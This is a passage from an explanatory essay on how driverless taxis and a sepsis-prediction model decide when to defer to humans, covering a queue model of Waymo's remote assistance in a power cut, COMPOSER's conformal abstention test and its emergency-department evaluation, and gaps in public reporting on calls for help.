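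Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Afterwards it began to send its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This is sensible, since data on the power cut makes a dark traffic light much easier to interpret. But that data cannot show whether other drivers will take turns or whether an officer is directing traffic, the situation behind one of Waymo's recalls in November 2026.

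### Why the calls arrived together

A simple queue model shows how a team large enough for ordinary days can fail in a power cut. The model uses Waymo's figures of 3,000 cars and 70 agents, and its other numbers are invented. If each answer takes one minute, the agents can handle 70 requests a minute.

On an ordinary day, each car requests help once every two hours because of a local problem, such as a badly parked van. Across the fleet, that averages 25 requests a minute. Because the causes are unrelated, the number per minute stays fairly close to that average and would almost never exceed 70.

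Then the power fails in a city with 600 of the cars. Each car there reaches a dark signal after every two minutes of driving and requests confirmation. The 2,400 cars elsewhere still need about 20 answers a minute, which leaves 50 for the city, or one per car every 12 minutes. Each car spends two of those minutes driving, one being helped and nine waiting, so about 500 of the 600 are standing still at any moment.

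Doubling the number of agents would still leave 360 cars stopped. But if the cars requested help at only one dark signal in ten, they would make about 29 requests a minute, and the original team could keep up. Reducing unnecessary requests can therefore help more than hiring agents, provided the cars can identify which intersections need a human decision.

The queue also changes when a car should call a human. The rule treats c, the penalty for a call, as fixed, but a call during a backlog blocks a road for longer and delays every car behind it in the queue. With L at 20, a rise in c from 1 to 4 lowers the confidence threshold for proceeding from 0.95 to 0.80. A car that is 90% sure should then call on an ordinary day but proceed during the backlog. A car that applies the rule in isolation has no information about this higher penalty. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society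 points out that some stalled taxis were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each request separately.

Since then, conditions affecting many Waymo cars at once have continued to stop them, though not always because requests for help went unanswered. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, and Waymo paused its service in the city again. Stopping at a flood is safer than driving into it, but a fallback manoeuvre that is safe for one car can obstruct traffic when many cars perform it at once.

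### A sepsis model that withholds its prediction

COMPOSER, a model developed at the University of California San Diego, predicts sepsis from hospital records but gives no prediction for patients who look unfamiliar. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes the model's hourly test for such patients, which is based on conformal prediction, a statistical method for judging whether a new case fits a set of earlier ones.

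1. A neural network condenses the patient's latest vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a short list of numbers.
2. The model compares this list with two reference sets from its training data, one taken from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. The less the list resembles the members of a set, the more unusual the patient is for that set.
3. For each set, the model calculates a p-value, the share of the set's own members that are at least as unusual as the new patient.
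4. If the p-value is 0.05 or less for both sets, the model labels the case "indeterminate" and stops. Otherwise it calculates a risk of sepsis.

For example, if each set has 1,000 members, a patient receives a score only if, in at least one set, more than 50 members are as unusual as the patient or more so.

The researchers tested COMPOSER on records from two American hospital systems, with more than 6 million hourly predictions. It abstained in roughly 20% of the hours without sepsis and 8% of those with it. It abstained more often in intensive care than in emergency departments. Typically, it abstained in every relevant hour for only about 1% of patients with sepsis.

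Even with a 5% cut-off, the model may abstain in more than 5% of ordinary hours. The researchers chose examples for the reference sets partly for having few missing measurements and small prediction errors, rather than at random, so an ordinary patient with an incomplete record can look unusual by comparison.

In intensive care at the second hospital system, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. The researchers attribute the difference to the abstentions, but COMPOSER also gives less weight to old measurements, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining.

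Like other methods based on distance from the training data, the test can miss a new disease that produces familiar readings. The study's most recent data ended in February 2020, just before the pandemic, which would have been a hard case for the method.

An abstention also isn't yet a call for help, and Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. They suggest that some cases could prompt extra laboratory tests, and that a hospital could track the share of abstentions each week or month and update the model when it rises. A later system, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, uses a language model to consider 19 possible diagnoses when COMPOSER's score falls in a range where it is a poor guide. This step addresses ambiguous scores, whereas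 the conformal test is meant for unfamiliar patients.

### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) examined two San Diego emergency departments after they began using COMPOSER in December 2022. Its alerts went to nurses, who each received an average of 1.65 per month, a far lighter load than the one that led Michigan to switch off its sepsis alerts in 2020. Nurses answered more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, and dismissed only about 6% without responding.

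The study compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before COMPOSER was introduced with 1,152 from the 145 days after. In the later period, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model based on the earlier data predicted that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), so there were about 22 fewer deaths than predicted. Staff completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments in 53.4% of cases, compared with an expected 48.4%.

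More than half of the estimated benefit depends on that prediction. The actual death rate before the introduction was 10.3%, so the observed fall was 0.8 percentage points. The other 1.1 points come from the model's estimate that deaths would otherwise have risen. An adjustment may well be justified, because the later period ran from December to April and the model accounted for seasonal effects, but any error in it would carry over into the estimated benefit.

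Recorded sepsis cases also rose, from about 7.2 a day to 7.9. As with Epic's updated model, the alerts may have added cases by prompting the tests and treatment that define sepsis. If those cases were milder, the death rate would fall even if treatment didn't improve. Multiplying the death rates by the daily cases gives about 0.74 sepsis deaths a day before the introduction and 0.75 after. But patients in the two periods were about equally ill when they developed sepsis, which counts against this explanation. A busier winter could also have increased the number of cases.

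The researchers acknowledge that they did not assign patients at random and had no comparison group from the same months, since all their emergency departments used the model. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two sites. Five months is too short to show whether nurses would keep responding, and the researchers did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. Several of the researchers had built COMPOSER. The results are encouraging for the alerting system as a whole but do not isolate the value of the abstentions.

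### Calls that leave no public record

When a remote agent helps a driverless taxi and the car drives on, no crash report, recall or news story follows. The public therefore learns mainly about calls for help that failed, as in San Francisco, and about dangers that a system never recognised. Judging remote assistance by those cases alone would make it look much worse than it is.

The companies could correct this impression by releasing figures, but they have released few. Markey asked how often cars request help and how often the answer changes what they do. Aurora replied only that the frequency varies, and May Mobility said that such numbers could mislead because companies measure them differently. Waymo told him that its cars resolve most requests before a person responds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*. This suggests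 that many of the calls are unnecessary, or that the cars are well designed and ask early while they keep working on the problem.

Waymo's staffing sets only a loose upper limit on how often its cars can get help from people. If all 70 agents worked without a break and took one minute per request, they could answer about 700,000 requests a week. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles in that time, so people could answer at most about one request every six miles, and the real rate could be a small fraction of that. Software agents are slightly better documented, because Anthropic has published how often its coding agent stops to ask, though not whether it stopped at the right moments.

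Even a complete count of calls for help would leave out the times a system should have called but did not. Finding those requires checking a random sample of the cases it handled alone, including ones that ended well. Hospitals can eventually do this because they learn which patients developed sepsis. A taxi company would have to review ordinary trips for near misses.

California's reporting rules are changing, but they may not fill the gap. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* supports replacing disengagement reports, after companies and others argued that the reports capture too many routine events with no bearing on safety. The DMV proposed collecting data on system failures, hard braking and immobilised driverless cars, and it adopted new rules in April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks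 and Transit*, 2026). A count of immobilised cars would cover deployed taxis, which the disengagement reports never did, and would register an event like the power cut, but it would omit requests that an agent answered in time.
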